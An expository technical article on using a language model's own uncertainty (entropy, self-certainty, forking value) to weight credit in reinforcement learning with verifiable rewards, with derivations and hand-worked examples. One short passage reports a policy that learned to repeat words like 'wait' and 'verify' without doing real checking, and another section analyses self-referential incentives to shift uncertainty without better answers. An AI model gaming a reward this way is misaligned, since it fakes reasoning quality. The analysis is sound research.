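# Using a model's own uncertainty to assign credit in training

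## How one reward is spread over a response, and where uncertainty enters

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer or coding tasks with a set of tests. A language model writes text one token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one token. The policy is the rule that turns the text so far into these probabilities, and training changes this rule. A response is one complete answer sampled from the policy, including any reasoning before the final line. The checker compares the final answer with a reference and returns a verifiable reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

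That one number has to guide changes at every position of the response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, gives typical response lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school arithmetic and up to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Many methods since 2025 use the policy's own uncertainty to decide which positions should count most. They modify a standard procedure that is simple enough to work by hand.

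### From four answers to one update

The procedure is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and measures each score against the rest of the group. The result is the advantage of response $i$:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the policy answers a problem four times and only the first answer is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Rarity matters here: had three of the four been correct, each success would have earned only 0.58 and the lone failure −1.73. If all four agree, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. (Some implementations divide by the sample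 standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5 instead.)

GRPO then hands $\hat A_i$ unchanged to every token of response $i$. The token at position $t$ contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each response, then over the $G$ responses, and adjusts the policy to increase the result. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the policy being updated, divided by its probability when it was sampled, so it starts at 1. The objective rewards raising the ratio when the advantage is positive and lowering it when the advantage is negative. The clip removes any further gain once the ratio has moved $\varepsilon$ (often 0.2) from 1 in the rewarded direction. The last term penalises drift from a fixed reference model.

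The same advantage changes some tokens more than others. In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that the push on the sampled token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities) is roughly $\hat A_i(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. In the correct response above, a token drawn with probability 0.5 gets a push of 0.87, while one drawn with probability 0.99 gets 0.017. So the standard method already changes near-certain tokens very little, and any scheme that favours uncertain tokens strengthens this existing effect.

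The usual baseline in this literature is a refinement of GRPO, *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It makes four main changes:

- It raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2. Under a symmetric limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can climb only to about 0.012 in a round of updates, while a token at 0.9 has no effective ceiling.
- It discards prompts that the policy always or never solves and samples others to fill the batch.
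- It averages over all the tokens of a group together, so that a token in a long response counts as much as one in a short response.
- It replaces the flat penalty on overlong responses with a graded one.

DAPO also drops the reference-model term and scores wrong answers −1. The new score makes no difference after normalisation, since rewards of 1, −1, −1, −1 still give 1.73 and −0.58. Starting from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, the full recipe reached 50 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 30 for plain GRPO. DAPO changed the clipping limit to counter entropy collapse, a rapid fall in the policy's uncertainty early in training, after which its responses to a prompt become nearly identical and it hardly explores.

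### The credit-assignment problem

Neither method distinguishes between the tokens of a response. In the successful answer above, the token that determined the solution method and the token that closed a bracket both receive 1.73. Working out which tokens contributed to the success is the credit-assignment problem. *ERPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2027) points out that broadcasting one advantage to every token is a choice of estimator and does not imply that all tokens contribute equally.

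This crude rule works partly because the four advantages sum to zero. If all four responses open with the same words, the updates to those words' probabilities cancel. The cancellation is exact if each token has the same weight, as in DAPO. Once the responses diverge, each partial text occurs only once in the group, so training reinforces the bracket in the successful response and penalises sound algebra in a failed one. These errors in credit average out only over many samples, and longer responses contain more errors to average out.

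Most positions in a response probably deserve very little credit. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) took responses to competition problems from the MATH dataset and estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer before and after each reasoning step by sampling fresh continuations from both points. Most steps barely changed that chance. In their example response, a single step makes the difference, and the model always finishes correctly after it.

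One of the more compute-intensive remedies is a learned value function, a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that predicts the chance of success from each partial response. Another is to sample extra continuations from each prefix, as VinePPO does, which takes more compute as the response gets longer. The other main option is a process reward model, a separate network trained to score individual reasoning steps.

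Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *CreditFilter* that uniform advantages have largely replaced these in practice. Uncertainty is appealing because measuring it takes almost no extra computation. The policy already has to compute a full distribution over next tokens to write anything, and the spread of that distribution is a measure of uncertainty.

### Three measures of uncertainty

Token entropy is the most common. At position $t$, with probabilities $p_{t,j}$ over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

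$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. The entropy at a position doesn't depend on which token is drawn there, whereas surprisal, $-\log p_t(o_t)$, is specific to the drawn token $o_t$. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) carefully distinguish the two in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*. Entropy is the average surprisal over possible draws, so a position with low entropy can occasionally yield a very surprising token.

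Self-certainty scores a whole response. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed it for picking the best of several sampled answers. It measures how far each next-token distribution lies from the uniform one, averaged over the $n$ positions of the response:

$$\text{Self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_{t,j}\big)$$

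A choice between just two tokens shows how the three behave.

| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Surprisal, likelier token | Surprisal, other token | Self-certainty at this position ($V=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 0.325 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.511 |
| 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.614 |
| 99.9/0.1 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 6.908 | 2.761 |

Low entropy and high self-certainty both indicate a sharp distribution, but the two measures of confidence are not interchangeable. Once a distribution is sharp, its entropy is close to zero and can barely fall further. Self-certainty keeps rising as the distribution sharpens, because it gives every vocabulary entry the same weight, including those with almost no probability. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, those entries dominate the average.

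In practice, entropy is spread very unevenly across tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while working on AIME problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats. Only a fifth were above 0.672, which is slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. Words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "however", "suppose" and "since", had the highest average entropy. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas had the lowest.

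Entropy measures only the spread of the next-token distribution, so a high value does not necessarily mark a decision. The policy may have several ways to word the same thought, it may be split between two different methods, one of which works, or it may have no method for continuing. A 50/50 split has an entropy of 0.693 in all three situations. In a solution that Yu and colleagues print with the entropy of every token, the two highest values shown fall on "will" (1.664) and "solve" (1.727) in the phrase "we will solve the given equations", where another phrasing would probably have led to the same mathematics. The equations that follow, copied from the question, score close to zero. *ACPO* (2026) compared correct and incorrect responses to the same AIME problems and found similar entropy up to the first error, then markedly higher entropy in the incorrect ones, so some uncertain tokens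 in a failed response come after the mistake that caused the failure.

### Where uncertainty can enter

Uncertainty enters most directly through the weight on a token's update. A method multiplies the advantage $\hat A_i$ by a credit weight $w_{i,t}$ that depends on the uncertainty at position $t$. The high-entropy mask of Wang and colleagues, for instance, sets the weight to 1 for the most uncertain fifth of tokens and to 0 for the rest. Such weights are usually not negative, so they do not reverse the sign of the advantage. A rule that favours uncertain tokens therefore reinforces them more strongly in successful responses and penalises them more strongly in failed ones.

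Uncertainty can also determine where each scored unit begins and ends. VinePPO gives every token in a reasoning step the same advantage, which saves computation but requires a rule for where steps begin. One option is to start a step at a peak in entropy, but token-level peaks tend to cluster, which makes them awkward boundaries. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports the same problem in a related task, choosing points from which to branch into alternative continuations. Forcing the chosen peaks apart raised the pass rate from 12.0 to 15.3, and measuring entropy over whole sentences raised it further.

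A more radical method uses uncertainty as the reward itself. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) replaces $R_i$ in the GRPO formula with self-certainty. The method needs no checker, and the advantage measures how confident the model was in a response compared with the others in its group.

The last place where uncertainty can enter is supervised fine-tuning, which is outside reinforcement learning. The model learns to reproduce given texts, such as worked solutions, and the ordinary loss, $-\sum_t \log\pi(o_t)$, gives each token a weight of 1. A method can instead make that weight depend on the probability the model already assigns to the token, or weight whole examples in the same way. Supervised fine-tuning has no advantage term and penalises nothing, but it raises the same question of which tokens should get the update.

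### Stop-gradient, and what it leaves open

All four arrangements share a complication: the quantity that steers the update comes from the model that the update changes. Take a token weight that grows with entropy. Ignoring the clip, the objective contains the product $w\rho\hat A$, and both $w$ and $\rho$ depend on the model's parameters. By the product rule its gradient is

$$\hat A\,(w\,\nabla\rho + \rho\,\nabla w)$$

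The first term is the intended rescaled push on the sampled token. The second changes the weight itself. It would raise the entropy at that position in a successful response and lower it in a failed one, whichever token was sampled. Most methods remove this term with a stop-gradient, also called detaching, which means the software computes $w$ as usual but treats it as a constant when it differentiates. He and colleagues detach their entropy term so that entropy does not become a separate optimisation target.

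A stop-gradient blocks only this direct route. Each update still changes the distributions that determine the next batch of weights. When confidence is the reward, the policy can become more confident even without the direct route. GRPO treats rewards as fixed numbers and makes high-scoring responses more probable, so if confident responses score highest, the policy moves towards confidence.

Every method of this kind therefore raises two questions. The first is whether uncertainty identifies the tokens that deserve credit, meaning those where a different choice would have changed the chance of a correct answer. The second is whether the method creates a self-referential incentive, in which the policy is pushed to become more or less uncertain because its uncertainty affects its reward or its update, whether or not its answers improve. A better benchmark score doesn't answer either question.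 An entropy weight can raise accuracy by concentrating updates on the decisive tokens, but it might also do so by changing the overall size of the updates or by keeping the policy exploring for longer.

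## What a token's entropy can and cannot say about its share of the credit

Two papers from 2026 derive how a token's entropy relates to its effect on the chance of a correct answer. Three invented positions are enough to check the derivations by hand:

- A choice of method. The policy gives two methods a probability of 0.5 each. One leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, the other 10%.
- A choice of wording. The policy gives two synonyms a probability of 0.5 each, and half of its answers are correct after either.
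- A confident mistake. The policy gives 0.99 to a method that works 10% of the time and 0.01 to a method that works 90% of the time.

The choices of method and wording both have an entropy of 0.693 nats. The confident mistake has an entropy of 0.056.

### Credit in hindsight

He and colleagues ask how the next-token distribution would change if the outcome were already known. Let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far, and let $\pi(v\mid s)$ be the probability of token $v$. Among responses that pass through $s$ and end with reward $r$, some fraction continue with $v$, and this fraction is the hindsight probability $h(v\mid s,r)$. By Bayes' rule,

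$$\frac{h(v\mid s,r)}{\pi(v\mid s)}=\frac{p(r\mid s,v)}{p(r\mid s)}$$

A ratio above 1 means the outcome makes the token more likely in retrospect. At the choice of method, the policy succeeds half the time overall, so after a success the better method has a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. At the choice of wording, both ratios are 1, so the probabilities don't change. He and colleagues treat this shift in probability as the ideal credit. Computing it would require sampling new continuations from every alternative token, or using a second model to estimate the hindsight distribution, so they use it only for analysis.

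The logarithm of the ratio is the credit of one sampled token. Its average over outcomes and hindsight token choices is the conditional mutual information between the token and the reward. This equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between $h$ and $\pi$:

$$I(o_t;r\mid s_t)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,\pi)\big]=H(o_t\mid s_t)-H(o_t\mid r,s_t)\le H_t$$

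The second equality holds because averaging $h$ over the possible outcomes gives back $\pi$. The information is therefore the drop in uncertainty about the token once the reward is known. The remaining uncertainty $H(o_t\mid r,s_t)$ cannot be negative, so the information cannot exceed the token's entropy. It equals the entropy only if the outcome and the preceding text together determine the token. The choice of method carries 0.368 nats of information about the reward, out of a possible 0.693, and the choice of wording carries none.

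A token's entropy is therefore an upper bound on its expected credit, and is usually far above it. This measure of credit comes from *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021), which argues that credit assignment is hard when actions carry little information about the outcome, and that rare rewards are not the real obstacle. Adding a constant to every reward, for example, would remove the zeros without helping the policy learn. The paper also proves that the expected information at each step adds up to the information the whole trajectory carries about its return. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit (0.693 nats), so the expected credit of all the tokens in a response adds up to at most that much.

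In the AIME responses that Wang and colleagues analysed, a fifth of the tokens had more than 0.672 nats of entropy each. A 10,000-token response with that profile contains over 1,300 nats. Whether the answer is right can account for at most 0.693 of them, so at least 99.9% of the entropy is unrelated to correctness. Low entropy at a position rules out a large expected credit there, but the expected credit at a high-entropy position could be large or close to zero, which is why He and colleagues call entropy a capacity.

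They compared the entropy of tokens in correct and incorrect responses from their own training data. Low-entropy tokens had nearly the same distribution in both, but incorrect responses contained more tokens with very high entropy. They point out that this association can't show which choices mattered, because a position's entropy is the same whichever token the policy draws.

The ceiling also applies only to the average. At the confident mistake, the average information is 0.017 nats, well under the entropy of 0.056. But the policy's overall success rate from this point is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108, so if it draws the rare method and succeeds, the credit for that draw is ln(0.9/0.108) = 2.12 nats, almost forty times the entropy.

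### The forking value

Zhao and colleagues measure a token's effect in terms of the chance of success. Let $V_t$ be the chance that the response ends correctly given the text so far, if the policy goes on writing as it does now. Let $Q(s_t,x)$ be that chance once the next token is $x$. The forking value is the variance of $Q$ over the tokens that the policy might write next:

$$\nu_t=\sum_x \pi(x\mid s_t)\,\big(Q(s_t,x)-V_t\big)^2$$

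At the choice of method, $V_t$ is 0.5 and each option moves it by 0.4, so the forking value is 0.16. At the choice of wording, neither option moves $V_t$, so the forking value is 0. At the confident mistake, the likely method lowers the chance of success from 0.108 to 0.1 and the rare one raises it to 0.9, so the forking value is 0.99 × 0.008² + 0.01 × 0.792², or about 0.006.

These values have a fixed expected total along a response. Write $\delta_t=V_{t+1}-V_t$ for the change in the chance of success that the sampled token causes, and $V$ for the chance at the start. The proof takes four steps:

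1. Adding up all the changes gives $R-V$, because the chance of success starts at $V$ and ends at 1 or 0, which is the reward $R$.
2. Each change averages zero over the possible next tokens, since $V_t$ is itself the average of $Q$ over those tokens.
3. Changes at different positions are uncorrelated. By the time the policy reaches a later position, the earlier change is a fixed number, and the later change averages zero whatever that number is.
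4. Squaring both sides of step 1 and averaging over responses therefore leaves only the squared changes, and the average squared change at a position is its forking value. The other side becomes the variance of a 0/1 reward.

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nu_t\Big]=V(1-V)$$

If the choice of method is the first token of the response, $V$ is 0.5 and the total is 0.25. The choice accounts for 0.16 of this. After it, the chance of success is either 0.9 or 0.1, and in both cases the rest of the response accounts for 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total is an average over responses to the prompt, so one response may contain more forking value than another. It never exceeds 0.25, and it shrinks towards zero for prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves.

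Estimating $Q$ for every alternative at every position would be far too expensive in training, so Zhao and colleagues split the forking value into a cheap part and a costly one. Draw two next tokens independently from the policy. The variance of $Q$ is half the average squared difference between the two draws, and pairs that agree contribute nothing. So

$$\nu=C\,\kappa,\qquad C=1-\sum_x\pi(x)^2$$

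The fork probability $C$ is the chance that the two draws differ, and it follows directly from the policy's output distribution. The fork consequence $\kappa$ is half the average squared gap in success between draws that differ, and estimating it requires sampling continuations.

| Position | Entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Fork probability | Fork consequence | Forking value | Success now | Success with the better option |
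|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of method | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.500 | 0.32 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.9 |
| Choice of wording | 0.693 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| Confident mistake | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.32 | 0.006 | 0.108 | 0.9 |

Two success chances can differ by at most 1, so $\kappa$ is at most one half. Together with a standard inequality between $C$ and entropy, this gives

$$\nu\le \tfrac{1}{2}C\le C\le H$$

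Entropy again limits a token's forking value, $C$. A slightly tighter form of the bound, $C\le 1-e^{-H}$, limits a token with 0.01 nats of entropy to a forking value of about 0.01.

This limit is strict for a single token but weak for thousands combined. If half the tokens in a 10,000-token response have entropy below 0.01 nats, as in the AIME data, the inequality only limits their combined forking value to 25, a hundred times the largest possible total. So the inequality shows that each near-certain token matters little, but finding out whether they also matter little together requires measurement.

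### From forking value to a credit weight

The forking value describes a position before the policy samples a token, but training has to assign credit after the response has succeeded or failed. Zhao and colleagues connect the two by looking for the non-negative credit weight $w$ that minimizes the mean squared error between $wA$, where $A$ is the response's advantage, and $\delta_t$, the change that the token caused.

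The answer depends on the expected change once the outcome is known, which is $\nu_t/V_t$ among successful responses and $-\nu_t/(1-V_t)$ among failed ones. The first formula holds in the choice-of-method example. Of the successful responses, 90% used the better method and 10% the worse one, so the average change is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32, which equals 0.16/0.5. Within each class of response, the best weight is therefore proportional to the forking value times $1/V_t$ for successful responses or $1/(1-V_t)$ for failed ones. The factor $1/V_t$ gives more weight to a fork in a successful response if success was unlikely at that point. CreditFilter, the training method that Zhao and colleagues build on this result, leaves out both factors.

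CreditFilter also does not estimate the fork consequence. It ranks the tokens of each response by entropy and lowers the weight with rank, following the average fork probability at each rank. This assumes that the fork consequence is about the same at all ranks. The paper's measurements support this over most of the range, but the fork consequence peaks at the most uncertain tokens. The assumption can also fail completely at any single position. Zhao and colleagues give the example of two fair coin flips where the reward is the result of the second. Both flips have the same entropy and fork probability, but the first has a forking value of 0 and the second has a forking value of 0.25.

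Using rank creates another problem because a token's rank depends on text that the policy has not yet written. If a wrong turn leads to a long, confused passage, the uncertain tokens in that passage push the wrong turn down the ranking, and it loses credit because of its own consequences. To exclude this, the derivation must assume that the response's length and the number of later tokens with higher entropy carry no further information about the change at the current token once the text so far and the final outcome are known.

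*ACPO* found that entropy rises after the first error in a failed response, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Zhao and colleagues tested it with a regression on responses from the untrained base model. Across the most uncertain 2.5% of tokens as a whole, the departure from the assumption was within sampling error. In narrower bands, a departure appeared only among the most uncertain 0.25% of tokens in correct responses. Correcting for it raises the top 2.5%'s share of the ideal weight in correct responses from 25% to 28%, so looking ahead introduces little error, at least before training begins. They did not repeat the test on trained policies, and the pattern of uncertainty changes considerably with training.

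### Why a confident mistake looks unimportant

The choice of method and the confident mistake have the same fork consequence, 0.32. In both cases, the better option succeeds 90% of the time and the worse one 10%. The forking value of the confident mistake is only about 1/25 as large, even though correcting it would help more. Always choosing the better option would raise the success rate from 50% to 90% at the choice of method, and from about 11% to 90% at the confident mistake.

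The forking value and the mutual information both weight each alternative by its current probability under the policy. They therefore measure how much the outcome varies across the policy's current choices, which can be very different from how much the policy would gain by choosing differently. If the probability of the rare method fell to zero, both measures would be zero, however good the method was. An entropy weight has the same limitation, and so would a weight based on perfectly measured forking values.

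Part of the problem is inherent in learning from sampled responses. If all sixteen responses in a group reach the confident mistake, there is an 85% chance that none of them tries the rare method, and the group then contains no evidence about it. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a related result for whole prompts. The expected gradient is close to zero if the standard deviation of the reward is small, even when the average reward is far from the best achievable. For a 0/1 reward, that standard deviation is the square root of $V(1-V)$, and $V(1-V)$ is the expected total of the forking values. A prompt that the policy almost always fails therefore has little forking value to distribute and a weak expected gradient. Training may even entrench such errors. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) argues that standard GRPO lets wrong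 responses become increasingly confident, and proposes an extra penalty on them.

### The preference already in the gradient

The push on a sampled token's logit contains the factor $1-\pi$, which already favours uncertain positions. As He and colleagues note, the average of this factor over the policy's possible draws is $1-\sum_x\pi(x)^2$, which is the fork probability. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) derives the same expression for the expected squared length of the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits. Ordinary GRPO thus already contains the factor that CreditFilter takes from the output distribution, and weighting by entropy applies much the same preference a second time.

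Applying it twice is not necessarily an error, because the exact gradient of the success rate also contains the factor $1-\pi$. If we ignore clipping and the division by the standard deviation, and the weight depends only on the text before the token, as entropy does, then the expected update at each position is its exact share of the gradient multiplied by the weight. With uniform weights, every position gets the right share on average, and the errors in credit are noise. An entropy weight can remove much of the noise from thousands of near-certain tokens, but it also changes the shares. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal weight does not keep the update unbiased.

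Entropy weighting further slows the correction of the confident mistake, which was already slow with uniform weights. With uniform weights, the expected push on the better option's logit is its probability times its advantage over the average. That is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 at the choice of method and 0.01 × 0.792 = 0.008 at the confident mistake, a ratio of about 25. Multiplying each push by the entropy at its position increases the ratio to about 310.

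Averages also hide the most informative draws. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the exact size of the update to all the logits when the policy draws token $o$:

$$\|\Delta z\|=\eta\,|A|\,\sqrt{1-2\pi(o)+\textstyle\sum_x\pi(x)^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The square root is 0.71 for either option of a 50/50 choice. At the confident mistake it is 0.014 for the likely method and 1.40 for the rare one. When the policy stumbles on the better method and succeeds, the standard update is thus about twice as strong, for the same advantage, as at an even choice. An entropy weight suppresses this update because it depends on the position and ignores the draw. The high-entropy mask deletes it altogether, because a position with 0.056 nats is far from the most uncertain fifth. The surprisal of the rare token is 4.6 nats, so a rule that favours surprising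 tokens would keep it.

*GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that as the probability of the sampled token approaches 1, the ratio of the logarithm of its gradient size to the logarithm of the entropy also approaches 1. Here the gradient is that of the token's log-probability with respect to the logits. The convergence is slow. For a choice between two tokens, the ratio is still 1.48 at a probability of 0.99 and 1.36 at 0.999. The theorem covers only draws of the likely token. The two possible draws at the confident mistake have the same entropy, but their gradients differ in size by a factor of 99.

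The model usually samples likely tokens, however, so the relation between entropy and gradient size is visible in practice. Lv and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after 100 steps of DAPO and computed the gradient with respect to its parameters for every token of two responses to the same question. The size of the log-probability's gradient rose almost linearly with entropy on logarithmic scales. But the two responses had different advantages, and when the calculation included these advantages, tokens with similar entropy had clearly different gradients in the two responses.

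Entropy can therefore rank tokens by gradient size fairly well within one response but may fail to do so across responses. If one of four responses is correct, a token in it gets about three times the update of an equally uncertain token in a wrong one. If clipping removes a token's update, its gradient is zero however high its entropy. GMTS corrects for both effects by multiplying each token's entropy by the size of the coefficient that scales its gradient. This coefficient combines the advantage, the probability ratio and the effect of clipping, plus a reference-model term if the training method has one. GMTS then trains on the highest-scoring 20% of tokens.

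The corrected score better estimates how far a token will move the policy. Lv and colleagues use it to measure the token's importance, but a large update is not evidence that the token affected the answer. At equal advantage, a choice of wording and a choice of method produce gradients of the same size with respect to the logits.

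## When uncertainty-dependent credit gives a policy reason to change its uncertainty

When a token's weight depends on entropy, the policy's uncertainty affects the update, and the update changes the policy's uncertainty. This loop does not necessarily give the policy an incentive to change its uncertainty. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, say that an incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would increase the learner's performance. They call the incentive revealed if the learner would come to follow it given enough capacity and training, and hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist.

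A self-referential incentive exists when a policy could raise the score that training increases by changing its uncertainty without improving its answers. Whether this is possible depends on where entropy enters the calculation, so changing a single line of code can create or remove the incentive.

### Weights that the gradient can reach

Without a stop-gradient, a weight $w(H)$ that rises with entropy also pushes on entropy directly, raising it in successful responses and lowering it in failed ones. At the start of an update, when $\rho=1$, the gradient for one token is

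$$A\,\big[\,w\,\nabla\log\pi + w'(H)\,\nabla H\,\big]$$

where $w'$ is the slope of the weight and $A\,w'\,\nabla H$ is the extra term.

Some implementations use the log-probability in place of the ratio. With a constant weight the two versions have the same gradient at this point, but if the software differentiates the weight, the log-probability version gives

$$A\,\big[\,w\,\nabla\log\pi + \log\pi\; w'(H)\,\nabla H\,\big]$$

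Since $\log\pi$ is negative, the extra term changes sign. It now lowers entropy after a success and raises it after a failure, and the effect is stronger for more surprising tokens.

The extra term can outweigh the intended one. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the weight equals the entropy, and the response succeeds with an advantage of 1. The table gives the push on the logit of the more likely token.

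| Token drawn | Intended push | Extra push, ratio | Total, ratio | Extra push, log-probability | Total, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier token | +0.033 | −0.198 | −0.165 | +0.021 | +0.053 |
| Other token | −0.293 | −0.198 | −0.490 | +0.455 | +0.163 |

Both versions wrongly make one of the two tokens less likely after a success that used it. This happens to the likelier token with the ratio and to the rare token with the log-probability.

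The ratio version also has a systematic effect, because its extra term, averaged over all responses that pass through a position, is proportional to the average advantage there. Training would therefore make the policy more uncertain on paths that succeed more often than average for the prompt, and more confident on paths that usually fail. In a related problem, a regression model that divides its errors by its own predicted variance can reduce its loss by inflating that variance.

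Most published methods avoid this with a stop-gradient. The high-entropy mask and the ranks in CreditFilter don't need one because they are step functions of entropy, whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

### Detached weights

If a detached weight depends only on the text before the token, the expected update at each position is that position's share of the exact gradient multiplied by the weight. A similar result holds if the weight also depends on whether the response succeeded. Let $a_+$ be the token's weighted advantage in a successful response and $a_-$ its weighted advantage in a failed one. We can then derive the average update if we ignore clipping and treat the group's advantages as fixed.

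If the policy draws token $x$, the response succeeds with probability $Q(s,x)$. The average weighted advantage of that draw is therefore $a_- + (a_+-a_-)\,Q(s,x)$. The constant $a_-$ is the same for every token and drops out, because probabilities always sum to 1 and so $\sum_x \pi\,\nabla\log\pi = 0$. This leaves

$$(a_+-a_-)\sum_x \pi(x\mid s)\,Q(s,x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x\mid s)$$

The sum is the position's share of the exact gradient, and the factor in front of it is positive as long as successes score higher than failures. Raising the entropy at a position therefore helps only if it raises the chance of a correct answer.

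When credit is weighted by uncertainty, the total update is no longer the gradient of expected reward. If every position had its own parameters, the weights would affect only how fast each one learned. But the positions share one network's parameters, so a change that helps at one can hurt at another. Suppose that increasing some parameter raises the success rate by 0.3 through its effect at a confident position and lowers it by 0.2 through its effect at an uncertain one. The true gradient is +0.1. With a weight of 0.2 at the confident position and 1 at the uncertain one, the update is 0.06 − 0.2 = −0.14, which lowers the parameter and reduces the success rate. The weighting therefore biases the update, but not consistently toward higher or lower uncertainty.

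EAPO, the method of Yeo and colleagues, gives each token a weight that depends on the whole response. It rescales the token's entropy to a value $h$ between 0 and 1, then scores the token $4^{h}$ in a successful response and $4^{-h}$ in a failed one. It divides each score by the response's mean score so that the average weight is 1. That mean includes the scores of later tokens, and the token drawn now influences what the policy writes later. The weight therefore depends on the draw, so the derivation above no longer holds.

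An extreme example shows the effect. The policy is choosing between two wordings at an uncertain position ($h=1$), and half of its answers are correct after either. After the plain wording, every later token is confident ($h=0$). After the vague wording, every later token is uncertain ($h=1$). In a long response the later tokens determine the mean score, so the choice gets the following weights:

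| Wording | Weight after success | Weight after failure | Average credit with advantages of ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4/1 = 4 | 0.25/1 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.875 |
| Vague | 4/4 = 1 | 0.25/0.25 = 1 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 |

Training makes the plain wording more likely, although it is no more accurate. This pushes the policy towards text that it writes confidently, despite the stop-gradient. The contrast would be much weaker in real responses, because both wordings would lead to a mixture of confident and uncertain tokens. Other effects can also outweigh this push. For example, later in training, the EAPO policies of Yeo and colleagues were more uncertain than those trained with plain GRPO.

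If a method gave uncertain tokens the same extra weight in successes and failures, the plain wording would get a weight of 4 in both cases and the vague one a weight of 1. The average credit for each wording would then be zero, but only if the average advantage at that position is zero. The plain wording would gain on a path that succeeds more often than average and lose on one that usually fails.

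CreditFilter's ranks also depend on later tokens, so a wrong turn loses some of its penalty if it leads to a confused passage whose tokens are more uncertain. Zhao and colleagues halve a token's weight for every 10% of tokens in the response that are more uncertain than it if the response is correct, and for every 14% if it is wrong. A wrong turn therefore keeps 95% of its penalty when 1% of tokens are more uncertain, but only 37% when 20% are. In a regression on the untrained model, Zhao and colleagues found little dependence of this kind, which suggests that the incentive is weak at the start of training.

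### A bonus on the token's own advantage

Instead of multiplying the advantage, a method can add entropy to it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Exploration*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, use

$$A_t^{\text{shaped}} = A_t + \min\!\Big(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\Big)$$

with a detached entropy. They set $\kappa=2$ throughout, and $\alpha=0.4$ for GRPO. Because the bonus is never more than half the size of the advantage, a failed response always keeps a negative advantage.

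Without the cap, the bonus $b=\alpha H_t$ gives the policy no incentive to become more uncertain, even though the bonus grows with uncertainty. It is the same whichever token the policy draws, so it acts as a baseline, a constant that adds noise to individual updates but doesn't change their average. At a 90/10 choice, the bonus pushes the likelier token's logit up by $0.1b$ in 90% of draws and down by $0.9b$ in the other 10%, which averages to exactly zero.

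Cheng and colleagues contrast their bonus with an earlier method that rewarded words such as "wait" and "verify". The policy learned to repeat those words without doing any real checking. That reward depended on the token drawn, so it could not cancel.

The cap changes the average update because it depends on the advantage, which depends on whether the response succeeded. Suppose a position is uncertain enough for the cap to apply in both outcomes. If one of four responses is correct, the bonus changes the advantages from 1.73 and −0.58 to 2.60 and −0.29. The gap between them grows from 2.31 to 2.89, so by the derivation for detached weights, the average update at that position grows by 25%. If three of the four are correct, the advantages with the bonus are 0.87 and −0.87, and the average update shrinks by 25%. If half are correct, the bonuses are equal and cancel in the average.

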